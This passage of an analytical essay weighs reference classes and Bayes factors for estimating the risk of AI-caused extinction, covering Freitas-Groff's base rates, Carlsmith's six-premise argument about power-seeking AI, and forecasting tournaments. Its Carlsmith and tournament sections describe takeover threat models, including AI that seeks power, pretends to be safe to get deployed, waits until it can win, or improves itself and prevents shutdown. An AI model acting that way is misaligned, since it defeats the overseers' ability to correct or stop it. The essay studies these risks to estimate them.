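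The weighted average for this class over fifty years is 0.005 percent, about a ninth of the survival prior. The highest single figure, 0.056 percent, is for bioterrorism. It comes from extending a power law to eight billion deaths, the kind of extrapolation that Grilo rejected for wars.

Freitas-Groff thinks this reference class probably gives too low a figure for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and an AI pursuing goals might do it on purpose. He also thinks the figure could be too high, because researchers have at least examined whether asteroids and pandemics could cause extinction, while the danger from AI is harder to demonstrate.

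The choice between yearly risks and risks per event matters even more. The yearly risk of extinction from asteroids is tiny partly because large asteroids rarely hit Earth. If superhuman AI already exists, as the study assumes, the better comparison may be the chance of extinction once a threatening event has happened. That chance averages 0.12 percent, more than twenty times the yearly average. Freitas-Groff recommends the risk per event for anyone who expects most of the danger to come soon after superhuman AI is invented.

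### Species that met a more capable one

Much of the worry about AI starts from what humans did to other animals. In one reference class, Freitas-Groff asks what share of species die out when a much more capable species appears. He gives this class the most weight, and its fifty-year average is 6.7 percent in his summary but 8.2 percent in his detailed section.

About half of all megafauna species (the largest land animals) died out after humans spread around the world. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, none of the others has caused an extinction. So he also divides the half by eight to get 6.25 percent for a typical great ape, and by the 450 primate species to get 0.11 percent for a typical primate. He also uses projections of future mammal extinctions and the effects of mammals that people brought to islands. Each introduced predator raised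 a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores did not raise it.

Dividing by 450 estimates the harm an average primate species does to its neighbours, but few people fear an AI that is only as capable as an average primate. If the comparison is with the most capable species so far, no division is needed and the figure is 50 percent. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that humans may be an exception because they are the most intelligent species, in which case a still more intelligent AI could be more dangerous.

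He has no firm view on whether this reference class gives too high or too low an estimate, though he leans slightly towards too low. Unlike mammoths, which had no influence over what humans were like, humans get to design AI. The causes of death may also differ from those in an AI catastrophe, since the animals died from hunting and disease. He replies that in each case a species used its surroundings without regard for its neighbours, and an AI could do the same.

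Freitas-Groff also has to convert the timescale of animal extinctions into one for AI. Humans wiped out almost nothing in their first fifty years, so a year-for-year comparison would give a risk near zero. But an AI might do as much computation in a few decades as all humans did in the thousands of years before the megafauna disappeared, and on that basis he counts the whole extinction. His average gives weight to both conversions, neither of which comes from the fossil record.

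A commenter on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that the other human species that lived alongside *Homo sapiens* would be a closer comparison. Freitas-Groff had already considered this. He thought our species might have driven the Neanderthals to extinction, which would be one of roughly 18 species in the genus *Homo*, or 5.6 percent. He left the figure out because the evidence is unclear. Climate change seems to explain most of those extinctions, and some populations disappeared through interbreeding.

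### Threatening inventions

Inventions are the obvious reference class for a technology, and they also come closest to providing the false-alarm rate that was unavailable from the ignition and collider cases. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction, and none of them has caused it.

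To turn a record of zero extinctions into a probability, he uses a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. In effect, this treats the forecaster as having already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimate for the next one is

*0.5 / (1 + n) = 1 / (2 + 2n)*

which is the formula Ord preferred when he and MacAskill argued about pivotal centuries. With seven inventions it gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or 6.25 percent.

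Freitas-Groff counts threatening inventions in three ways. He gets about seven by working out what share of emerging technologies come with a plausible claim of extinction risk and applying that share to past technologies. He gets nine by sorting the threatening inventions into distinct categories, and about 81 by counting them individually. The weighted average of the three estimates is 3.9 percent. The next table adds a case with no inventions and one with 999. Its last column shows the highest true risk per invention at which the harmless record would still be at least 1 percent likely.

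| Threatening inventions, all harmless | Estimate for the next | Risk at which the record is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no limit |
| 7 | 6.25% | 48% |
| 9 | 5% | 40% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| 999 | 0.05% | 0.46% |

Counting 81 inventions instead of seven cuts the estimate tenfold, and it would take 999 to bring it down to the survival prior. There is no correct number to count, and someone who treats dynamite, the machine gun and the hydrogen bomb as three inventions will get a lower risk from AI than someone who groups them together as weapons.

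Every entry in the record lowers the estimate, so it is as high as 6.25 percent because it started at 50 percent. A forecaster who began at 0.1 percent, with a prior worth 500 observations instead of one, would still be at 0.099 percent after seven harmless inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the estimate depends heavily on the prior and says it should perhaps serve as an upper bound, since it ignores everything else we know, including how long humanity has survived. The last column supports the weaker conclusion that seven or nine harmless inventions are too few to rule out a risk of 10 or even 30 percent.

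The tally also has a weakness as a measure of false alarms, because Freitas-Groff counted inventions that he could imagine causing extinction, whether or not experts warned about them at the time or their warnings survived criticism. It suggests that frightening stories are easy to make up, but it doesn't show how often a false one persuades people who have studied it.

### The remaining classes

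He gives much less weight to two further classes. The first, serious defects in cars, drugs and meat, averages 2.3 percent, but that average combines the share of car models recalled, which is more than half, with the chance of dying from recalled meat, which is about one in five billion. The second, deaths caused by existing AI systems, gives 0.07 percent. He gets this figure by fitting curves to a few dozen incidents at most and extending them to eight billion deaths, but none of the curves passes a test of fit. The summary also lists a geometric mean for this class that is higher than its largest member, which is impossible, so at least one of those numbers is wrong.

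Freitas-Groff also estimated what share of humanity's resources superhuman AI would control, using governments and corporations as one comparison. The estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between these figures and those for extinction. But as he explained in the forum comments, AI could control resources on people's behalf, so a large share need not mean that people have lost their autonomy.

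### Two averages, a hundredfold apart

The weighted arithmetic mean of all the extinction classes is 3.75 percent, which is 116 times the weighted geometric mean of the same data, 0.032 percent.

The arithmetic mean averages the probabilities, while the geometric mean here averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. With equal weight on the three main classes, whose estimates are 0.0054, 3.9 and 6.7 percent, the arithmetic mean is 3.5 percent and the geometric mean is 0.54 percent. If the lowest estimate falls to a tenth of its value, the arithmetic mean barely changes, while the geometric mean drops by more than half, to 0.25 percent.

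Very small numbers can dominate a geometric mean. One of the known threats, a collapse of the vacuum of space, has a yearly probability of at most 10^−660. If it had equal weight among the 16 yearly estimates, it would lower the class's geometric mean by about 41 orders of magnitude. Freitas-Groff prevents this by replacing zeros with the next-lowest value, and this figure is effectively zero. That is sensible, but it makes the geometric mean depend on a choice about how to treat negligible probabilities.

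A geometric mean makes sense when several people estimate the same quantity and err by similar multiples in both directions. An arithmetic mean suits rival hypotheses of which only one can be right, as Greenblatt argued about the war data, and reference classes look more like rival hypotheses. If superhuman AI resembles a new species, the risk is several percent, and if it resembles an asteroid, the risk is close to zero. A forecaster who is unsure which it resembles has a mixture prior and should add the two risks, each weighted by the probability that its comparison is the right one.

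On that reading, even a small weight on the species class raises the total considerably. With 1 percent on that class and 99 percent on known threats, the total is 0.07 percent, which is more than the survival prior for fifty years. With 10 percent on the species class, the total is 0.67 percent. The arithmetic mean is only as reliable as its weights, though, and Freitas-Groff chose his by intuition.

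### Reference class tennis

With this much freedom, people can pick whichever class gives the answer they want. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", using self-improving AI as the example. A blogger called taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson classed it with four earlier jumps in growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that it is foolish to expect things to go on much as before.

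Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion, dismissing any further argument about the details as a sign of bias. He accepts that ignoring the details can be right for homework. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which they said was usual for them. Asking them about last time and ignoring their plans would have given a better forecast. Yudkowsky argues that this works because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. Farming and self-improving AI are not alike in that way, so experiments with students can't show that we should stop thinking after comparing them.

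Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and had never tried to halt the debate. He saw a continuum from outside views, which use surface features that have proved widely useful, to inside views, which use deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He doubted that Yudkowsky's concepts were well grounded. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end discussions. But he said that in cases like this people search selectively for a reference class that supports a conclusion they already hold, and that calling the result an outside view hides the search.

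Hanson is right that long chains of untested concepts deserve suspicion, and people can say so while continuing to argue. But selective search is a serious problem even among people who argue in good faith. If someone would have cited a supporting reference class whatever the truth about AI, their finding one has a Bayes factor of about 1.

Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should only be a starting point. A forecaster should then consider further arguments and multiply the odds by the Bayes factor that each implies. He also finds the charge of "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own preferred class, less damaging than it sounds, because some classes are more plausible than others and a long list at least shows which ones a forecaster must rely on to reach a high or low figure. On his own list, forecasters can reach a high figure only by relying on what humans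 did to other animals.

Updating in this way does not settle which reference class fits AI, however. Suppose an argument about AI has a Bayes factor of 3. If the prior comes from seven harmless inventions, the argument raises the odds from 1:15 to 3:15, a probability of 16.7 percent. If the prior comes from known threats, the argument raises the probability from 0.005 percent to 0.016 percent. Two people who agree on the argument's strength can therefore reach probabilities that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

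A forecaster can also count the argument twice. AI is classed as a threatening invention because somebody can tell a story in which it kills everyone. A forecaster who starts from 6.25 percent has already used that fact and shouldn't count it again. Only evidence that sets AI apart from the other threatening inventions should move the estimate, such as signs that it pursues its own goals or that the story about it has survived stronger criticism.

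Another commenter on the forum post objected that the reasons for doubting each class "are overpowering", since AGI could threaten all carbon-based life, for instance by removing oxygen from the air to protect its machinery. If so, no class fits well, which is a reason to trust all of these numbers less but does not by itself make the risk high. Freitas-Groff commented there that the exercise had lowered his own probability of extinction, though it remained above the priors in the study. He gave no figure, so we can infer only that he thinks the other evidence has a Bayes factor above 1.

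### How much the choice of class decides

The table shows how strong the evidence must be to reach two forecasts for extinction by 2070 from each starting point.

| Starting class | Fifty-year prior | Factor needed for 10% | Factor needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threats | 0.0054% | 2,061 | 18,552 |
| Past centuries (survival prior) | 0.05% | 222 | 1,998 |
| Threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.7 | 24 |
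| Species displaced by a more capable one | 6.7% | 1.5 | 14 |

The evidence needed to raise a low extinction prior to a 10 percent forecast depends mostly on the choice of reference class. Someone who starts from past centuries needs evidence that multiplies the odds by more than 100, the level statisticians call decisive, while someone who starts from threatening inventions needs about as much as one modest clinical trial provides. Switching from known threats to displaced species changes the odds by a factor of 1,330, more than most people would claim for any argument about AI.

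An optimist can fairly object that the two higher priors are fragile, since one depends on a 50 percent starting point and the other on the number of apes used as the divisor. But to keep the fifty-year figure near 0.05 percent, the optimist has to be about 99 percent sure that superhuman AI doesn't belong in the reference classes behind those priors. Humanity's long survival can't justify that confidence, since no earlier century had superhuman AI.

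Forecasts of 50 percent or more still need a further factor of 14 or 24 after the choice of class. Only one class in the study, the megafauna that humans wiped out, gives a prior that high by itself. Anyone who makes such a forecast therefore needs either a strong reason to compare humans to those megafauna or an argument about AI in which each step holds up.

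## Carlsmith's six premises and his discount for the outside view

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, split the case for AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070. His report is the fullest attempt to derive a probability from a specific argument. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10 percent.

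The survival prior gives a 0.049 percent chance of extinction over the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. Carlsmith's forecast of 5 percent implies a Bayes factor of about 107, and his 2022 forecast of 10 percent implies about 230. Both factors are somewhat too high because he was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction.

### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people.

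Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differ from what its designers intended may try to gain and keep power. It might also work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup.

Each probability in his list assumes that the premises before it are true. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost (65 percent).
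2. They will have strong incentives to do so (80 percent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent).
5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent).
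6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

*0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051*

The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he invites readers to substitute theirs. On the second premise, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, but allows that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without either.

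Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. With methods like today's, developers search for systems that score well on measurable behaviour, without directly choosing the systems' goals or fully understanding them. But developers can also train systems not to seek power in observable ways, limit the systems' capabilities, and test them before release. A system might pretend to be safe to get deployed, but he thought this was fairly specific behaviour that people would be looking out for.

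If the third premise is true, dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, and Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to deploy them and put pressure on the rest. He still gives the fourth premise only 65 percent, because smaller failures would probably have come first as warnings, and companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a trillion dollars of damage. He gives the fifth premise only 40 percent because that much damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

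Carlsmith calls the result unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, which corresponds to Bayes factors from 21 to 1,360. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. The 2022 note gives a new total without new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. Raising the third premise from 40 to 78 percent would have been enough to reach 10 percent, as would raising each of the first five by a seventh.

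### A discount of unknown size

Carlsmith also records two doubts about the argument as a whole. The picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also notes that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, who, like him, are heavily selected for being worried about it. He says he has tried to "hazily incorporate" these and other outside-view considerations into his probabilities, and admits that this is difficult.

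These doubts are reasonable. His doubt about his colleagues bears on the false-alarm rate, since people selected for their concern would probably accept the argument even if it were wrong. His doubt about specific visions resembles Thorstad's complaint about detailed claims but is milder.

However, Carlsmith doesn't say how much he took off. If he lowered each of the first five premises' probabilities by a tenth of its value, the total would have been 8.7 percent without the discount. Those five barely noticeable adjustments would then have removed about two fifths of the estimated risk.

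This makes his estimate hard to combine with a prior. Treating the 5 percent as a pure inside view and lowering it because humanity has survived so long may count the outside view twice, but accepting it unchanged means trusting a correction of unknown size. Carlsmith also didn't reach his estimate by multiplying the odds of the survival prior, so the factor of 107 measures how far his forecast is from that prior, and he might not endorse it as a measure of the evidence.

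He could have made the discount explicit with a mixture prior, by giving some weight w to the possibility that his general picture is right and the rest to the survival prior:

*total = w × (risk if the picture is right) + (1 − w) × 0.049%*

A forecaster who gives a weight of one half to a picture with a 10 percent risk arrives at a total of 5 percent, and so does one who gives a weight of one tenth to a picture with a 50 percent risk. Evidence that the picture is right could raise the first forecaster's estimate to at most 10 percent, but could raise the second's to as much as 50 percent. Carlsmith's six probabilities don't show which of the two he is closer to.

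### Where the survival record bears

How long humanity has survived is no evidence about the first three premises, which concern what engineers will be able to build, what companies and governments will want, and how hard it is to give a machine the right goals. Other outside views may bear on them, such as how often past forecasts about technology came true.

The sixth premise is mostly about values, and the survival record doesn't help in assessing it either. A future in which AI systems hold all the power might still be good if those systems had good goals or good lives. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems would adopt good goals just because the goals are right, so he gives the premise a 95 percent probability.

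The outside view bears on whether people can recover from a disaster. Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so a disaster can clearly do more than a trillion dollars of damage and still be survivable, at least when the cause is a virus. This is some reason to doubt the fifth premise, that the damage would grow until people permanently lost power.

Carlsmith expects that after a frightening failure, companies would recall products and governments would pass laws or sign agreements, and he thinks such responses could well be enough to avert catastrophe. He points out that nuclear accidents contributed to big cuts in the use of nuclear power, that by 2021 nuclear weapons had spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have avoided human cloning largely for ethical reasons. This evidence of restraint covers less than a century,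 but it is more relevant than humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries because it concerns people controlling dangerous inventions.

He also describes how correction could fail. AI might improve too fast for people to learn from its failures. Careful developers might lose out to careless ones if safety is expensive. Some systems might behave well for a long time after deployment and seek power only once they were likely to succeed, which none of the technologies that people have restrained so far could do.

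An optimist who accepts Carlsmith's other five figures but wants the total to match the survival prior would have to lower the probability of the fifth premise from 40 percent to 0.38 percent, or about 1 in 260. Freitas-Groff's formula for threatening inventions would give a figure that low only if people had already contained about 130 incidents of this kind, each causing a trillion dollars in damage, without once losing control. No AI system has yet done damage on that scale.

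The optimist can do better by spreading the doubt across several premises. Dividing each of the first five probabilities by about 2.5 also brings the total down to the survival prior, and leaves each of them between 16 and 32 percent, which doesn't look extreme. But the optimist would have to defend most of these reductions with arguments about technology and incentives, because the survival record only supports lowering the chance that people fail to recover.

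### The superforecasters' estimates

Carlsmith's probabilities were one person's judgement, and his employer, Open Philanthropy, paid to have others check them. It recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment, whose superforecasters (people with a record of highly accurate forecasts on short-run questions in tournaments) reviewed the report and gave their own probabilities for its premises. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that year in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

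The table gives the median forecast for each premise. The last two columns multiply the figures down to that row.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Carlsmith, running product | Superforecasters, running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
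| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.52% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.21% |

The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises twice the joint probability he did. These premises are that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make. The superforecasters put the chance that power-seeking AI systems would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at about 10 percent, close to his 13.5 percent.

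The main disagreement is over whether such damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power. Carlsmith put the probability at 40 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 5 percent. By Freitas-Groff's formula, 5 percent is a reasonable estimate for someone who has seen nine such incidents, all of them contained. The superforecasters had seen none, so their optimism must come from a wider record of people recovering from disasters, or from a view about how limited the AI systems would be.

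Part of the remaining gap is about ethics. Carlsmith sees the sixth premise as largely a philosophical question and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. If the forecasters had given that premise his 95 percent instead of their 40 percent, the product of their estimates would be 0.5 percent.

When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, the superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent. They also gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6 percent chance that losing control of it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. The 6 percent can be consistent with the 1 percent, since it is conditional on AGI and covers 130 more years. The 40 percent is harder to reconcile with the 80 percent they gave to APS systems. Carlsmith notes that AGI and APS systems are different thresholds, but leaves open whether they differ enough to explain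 the gap.

The review lowered Carlsmith's confidence only slightly. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasts on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. But he accepted that the lower forecasts had to make him somewhat less worried, since higher ones would have made him more worried.

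The size of that update depends on how predictable the result was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superforecasters would give a lower probability than Carlsmith 80 percent of the time if catastrophe is coming and 95 percent of the time if it isn't. Their low forecast then has a Bayes factor of 0.84, which lowers a 10 percent probability of catastrophe to 8.6 percent, so a small update is reasonable. It would be too small if Carlsmith had underestimated how often superforecasters recognise a real danger. Readers can't check his reply that he had already allowed for their scepticism, because that allowance is part of the undisclosed discount.

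### Does multiplying bias the answer?

The other reviewers Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* differed far more than he and the superforecasters did. Thorstad gave the six premises 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5 and 98 percent, which multiply to about 0.00002 percent, more than 2,000 times below the survival prior. His total is this low mainly because of the third premise, where he wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power, and the fifth, where he doubted that people could lose power permanently. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for each of those two, Thorstad's total would be 0.7 percent.

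At the other extreme, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares put the total above 77 percent, which implies a Bayes factor of nearly 7,000. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but called that number "much too low". One of his objections was that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as requiring a series of things to go wrong. Soares thought it more natural to see it as something that could happen in many ways.

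The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He would have asked what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone with consistent probabilities should reach the same risk estimate with either question, but someone reluctant to go above 90 percent can reach very different ones. If safety requires five things to go right and they give each a 90 percent chance, the chance of safety is 59 percent and the risk is 41 percent.

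Yudkowsky calls the general problem the "multiple stage fallacy". A commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews illustrated it with steps that nobody doubts, such as that empty space has not collapsed in the meantime. If a forecaster, out of modesty, gives each step only 99 percent, ten such steps cut the estimate by almost a tenth, even though they contain no real uncertainty.

A more serious mistake is failing to update on the earlier premises. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that three premises each have a 90 percent chance of being true if control is hard and a 10 percent chance if it is easy. Taken separately, each premise has a probability of 50 percent, and multiplying the three probabilities gives 12.5 percent. But if the first premise is true, control is probably hard, so the probability of the second rises to 82 percent,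 and the probability of the third, given the first two, rises to 89 percent. The correct product is 36.5 percent, almost three times as high.

Multiplying is therefore sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith's are meant to, and he raised the probability of the fourth premise "a lot" because of the second and third. It is hard to know whether he raised it enough, because that requires imagining a world where the first three premises, all uncertain, have already come true.

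He also tested his result by merging premises. A three-step version, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, gives 4.6 percent. This is only mildly reassuring, because he tried to make the versions consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises would leave out some catastrophes even if each probability were correct. People might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for these cases. Soares thinks other routes add much more.

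Using too few premises can cause the opposite error. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replied to a critic that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. His own report may be an example, since he later acknowledged that arguments for AI risk, his report included, rarely examine the trade-offs facing an AI that is not yet strong enough to be sure of winning. Adding a seventh premise, that such an AI would find trying to take power worthwhile, with a probability of 50 percent would halve his total to 2.6 percent. But a reader who had already allowed for this doubt in the fourth and fifth premises would be counting it twice.

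The superforecasters' numbers are a partial test of whether multiplying lowers estimates. Their final medians multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the 1 percent they gave directly, which fits Soares's view. In the first round, when 21 superforecasters worked alone, the gap went the other way, with medians that multiplied to 0.9 percent and a direct median of 0.3 percent. The test is only partial because the product of several medians need not match the median of the products, as different people can be in the middle on different questions.

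Individual answers make a better comparison. One superforecaster's answers on the six premises multiply to 0.007 percent, but the same person's direct answer to the overall question was 5 percent. Another's multiply to 0.4 percent, with a direct answer of 15 percent. A third's nearly matched, at 7.8 and 7.7 percent. Since the overall question was roughly whether all six premises are true, other routes to catastrophe shouldn't explain the two large gaps, unless those forecasters read the question more broadly. For the group, the final product of 0.2 percent implies a Bayes factor of about 4, and the direct answer of 1 percent implies about 21.

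## Forecasting tournaments: what experts and superforecasters did with base rates

The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report were judging a single argument. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, had already asked more people broader questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, disease and other threats to humanity. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of these threats or on existential risk in general. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent.

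Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the survival prior is 0.078 percent, so these forecasts imply Bayes factors of about 5 for the superforecasters and 40 for the experts. Extinction here includes a fall in the world population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' factor is not much more than the 3 that MacAskill assigned to a modest clinical trial, and even the experts' factor is below the 100 that statisticians call decisive.

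### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Most forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, which doesn't work for extinction because feedback comes decades too late and nobody would be alive to be rewarded for predicting it correctly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommended also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, a method called reciprocal scoring. For the tournament's questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also guessed what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning higher scores for closer guesses.

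There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to it and scored others on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. But that test needed questions with known answers, which a question about 2100 doesn't have.

Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in discussion with a team. The institute offered prizes for good written reasons, hoping the two sides would persuade each other.

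Those who did best at reciprocal scoring were less worried about AI. In the top fifth, the 16 superforecasters had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction by 2100 and the five experts had 0.24 percent, which imply factors of about 1.1 and 3 over the survival prior. However, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other. This may weaken an optimist's argument that the best judges in the tournament stayed close to the survival prior.

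### Forecasts by date

The forecasts for earlier years show that neither group simply applied a constant rate.

| Extinction by | Survival prior | Superforecasters | Implied factor | AI experts | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.008% | 0.0001% | 1/80 | 0.02% | 2.5 |
| 2050 | 0.028% | 0.03% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 40 |
| 2100 | 0.078% | 0.38% | 4.9 | 3% | 40 |

The superforecasters placed more than nine tenths of their estimated risk after 2050. They seem to have expected the danger to come from a technology that was still decades away. The experts expected it sooner and placed over a third of their estimated risk before 2050.

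The superforecasters also put natural risk below the survival prior. Their median for extinction from non-human causes by 2100 was 0.0043 percent, about an eighteenth of the prior. Their figure for AI was 89 times their figure for natural risk, so they did not treat humanity's long survival as a limit on the risk from AI. Like Ord, they gave natural hazards a very low probability and AI a much higher one, though their figure for AI was far below his.

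The survival prior covers every cause of extinction, so it is fairer to compare it with the forecasts for all causes together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these as 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts, which imply factors of 13 and 82.

The median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years, was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI experts. Humanity's survival is weak evidence about this risk, because humanity could have lost a tenth of its people many times and still be here. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, doubts that anything in recorded history qualifies. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over several decades. If nothing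 has qualified in 2,000 years, the formula that Ord preferred gives a prior of 1.9 percent for a catastrophe of any kind by 2100. The superforecasters' median for AI alone is barely above that prior, and specific arguments would have to multiply the prior odds by only 7 to reach the experts' median.

Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median gives a rough estimate of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe was to kill nearly everyone. The result is 18 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for experts, so the two groups disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' figures give only 2 percent. Alexander suggests that people rated AI as more lethal because it could hunt down survivors.

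### What the forecasters started from

Each team wrote a joint summary of its reasons, so the experts' reasons can't be neatly separated from the superforecasters'. The passages Hadshar quotes mention base rates but include no calculations based on them. As with Carlsmith's estimate, the implied factors measure only how far the forecasts are from the survival prior.

Teams arguing for low probabilities used two kinds of outside view. The first was that killing everybody is hard. One team thought the logistics made extinction very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", and another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to go after them. The second was the track record of technology forecasts. Enthusiasts had wrongly predicted human-level AI before, so several teams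 discounted the latest predictions.

The arguments for high estimates were mostly about mechanisms, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on supply chains, or an AI that improves itself and then prevents people from shutting it down. Some forecasters added that an AI would have to succeed only once. They also noted that AI had recently progressed faster than people predicted.

Where history provided a clear base rate, the two groups' forecasts were much closer. Alexander estimates from the record of natural plagues that there is about a 20 percent chance of another large one by 2100. The experts said 8 percent and the superforecasters 4, which he considers reasonable given modern medicine. If both started from 20 percent, the experts divided the odds by about 3 and the superforecasters by 6. The superforecasters therefore adjusted a solid base rate more for better medicine than they adjusted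 the survival prior for AI.

Some participants may have started from other people's estimates instead. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier forecasts, four of them 5 percent. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Another suspected that people treated Ord's 10 percent as the most extreme respectable answer. To the extent that this happened, the experts' 3 percent reflects Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates and shouldn't count as separate support for them.

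After the tournament, the institute asked participants to forecast extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has an equally profound effect. The assumption raised the median forecast from 0.225 to 1 percent among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2 to 6 percent among the experts. If all the danger came from AGI built by 2070, the superforecasters' two figures would fit a mixture prior with 22.5 percent of its weight on AGI by that date. But assuming AGI narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement was about what would happen once AGI existed.

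At least one person has since used the superforecasters' numbers as the prior for his own calculation. The superforecasters had already spent months discussing self-improvement, shutdown and the rest, so only evidence they lacked or misjudged should move an estimate that starts from theirs.

### Why so few minds changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were updating by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved embarrassingly wrong. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

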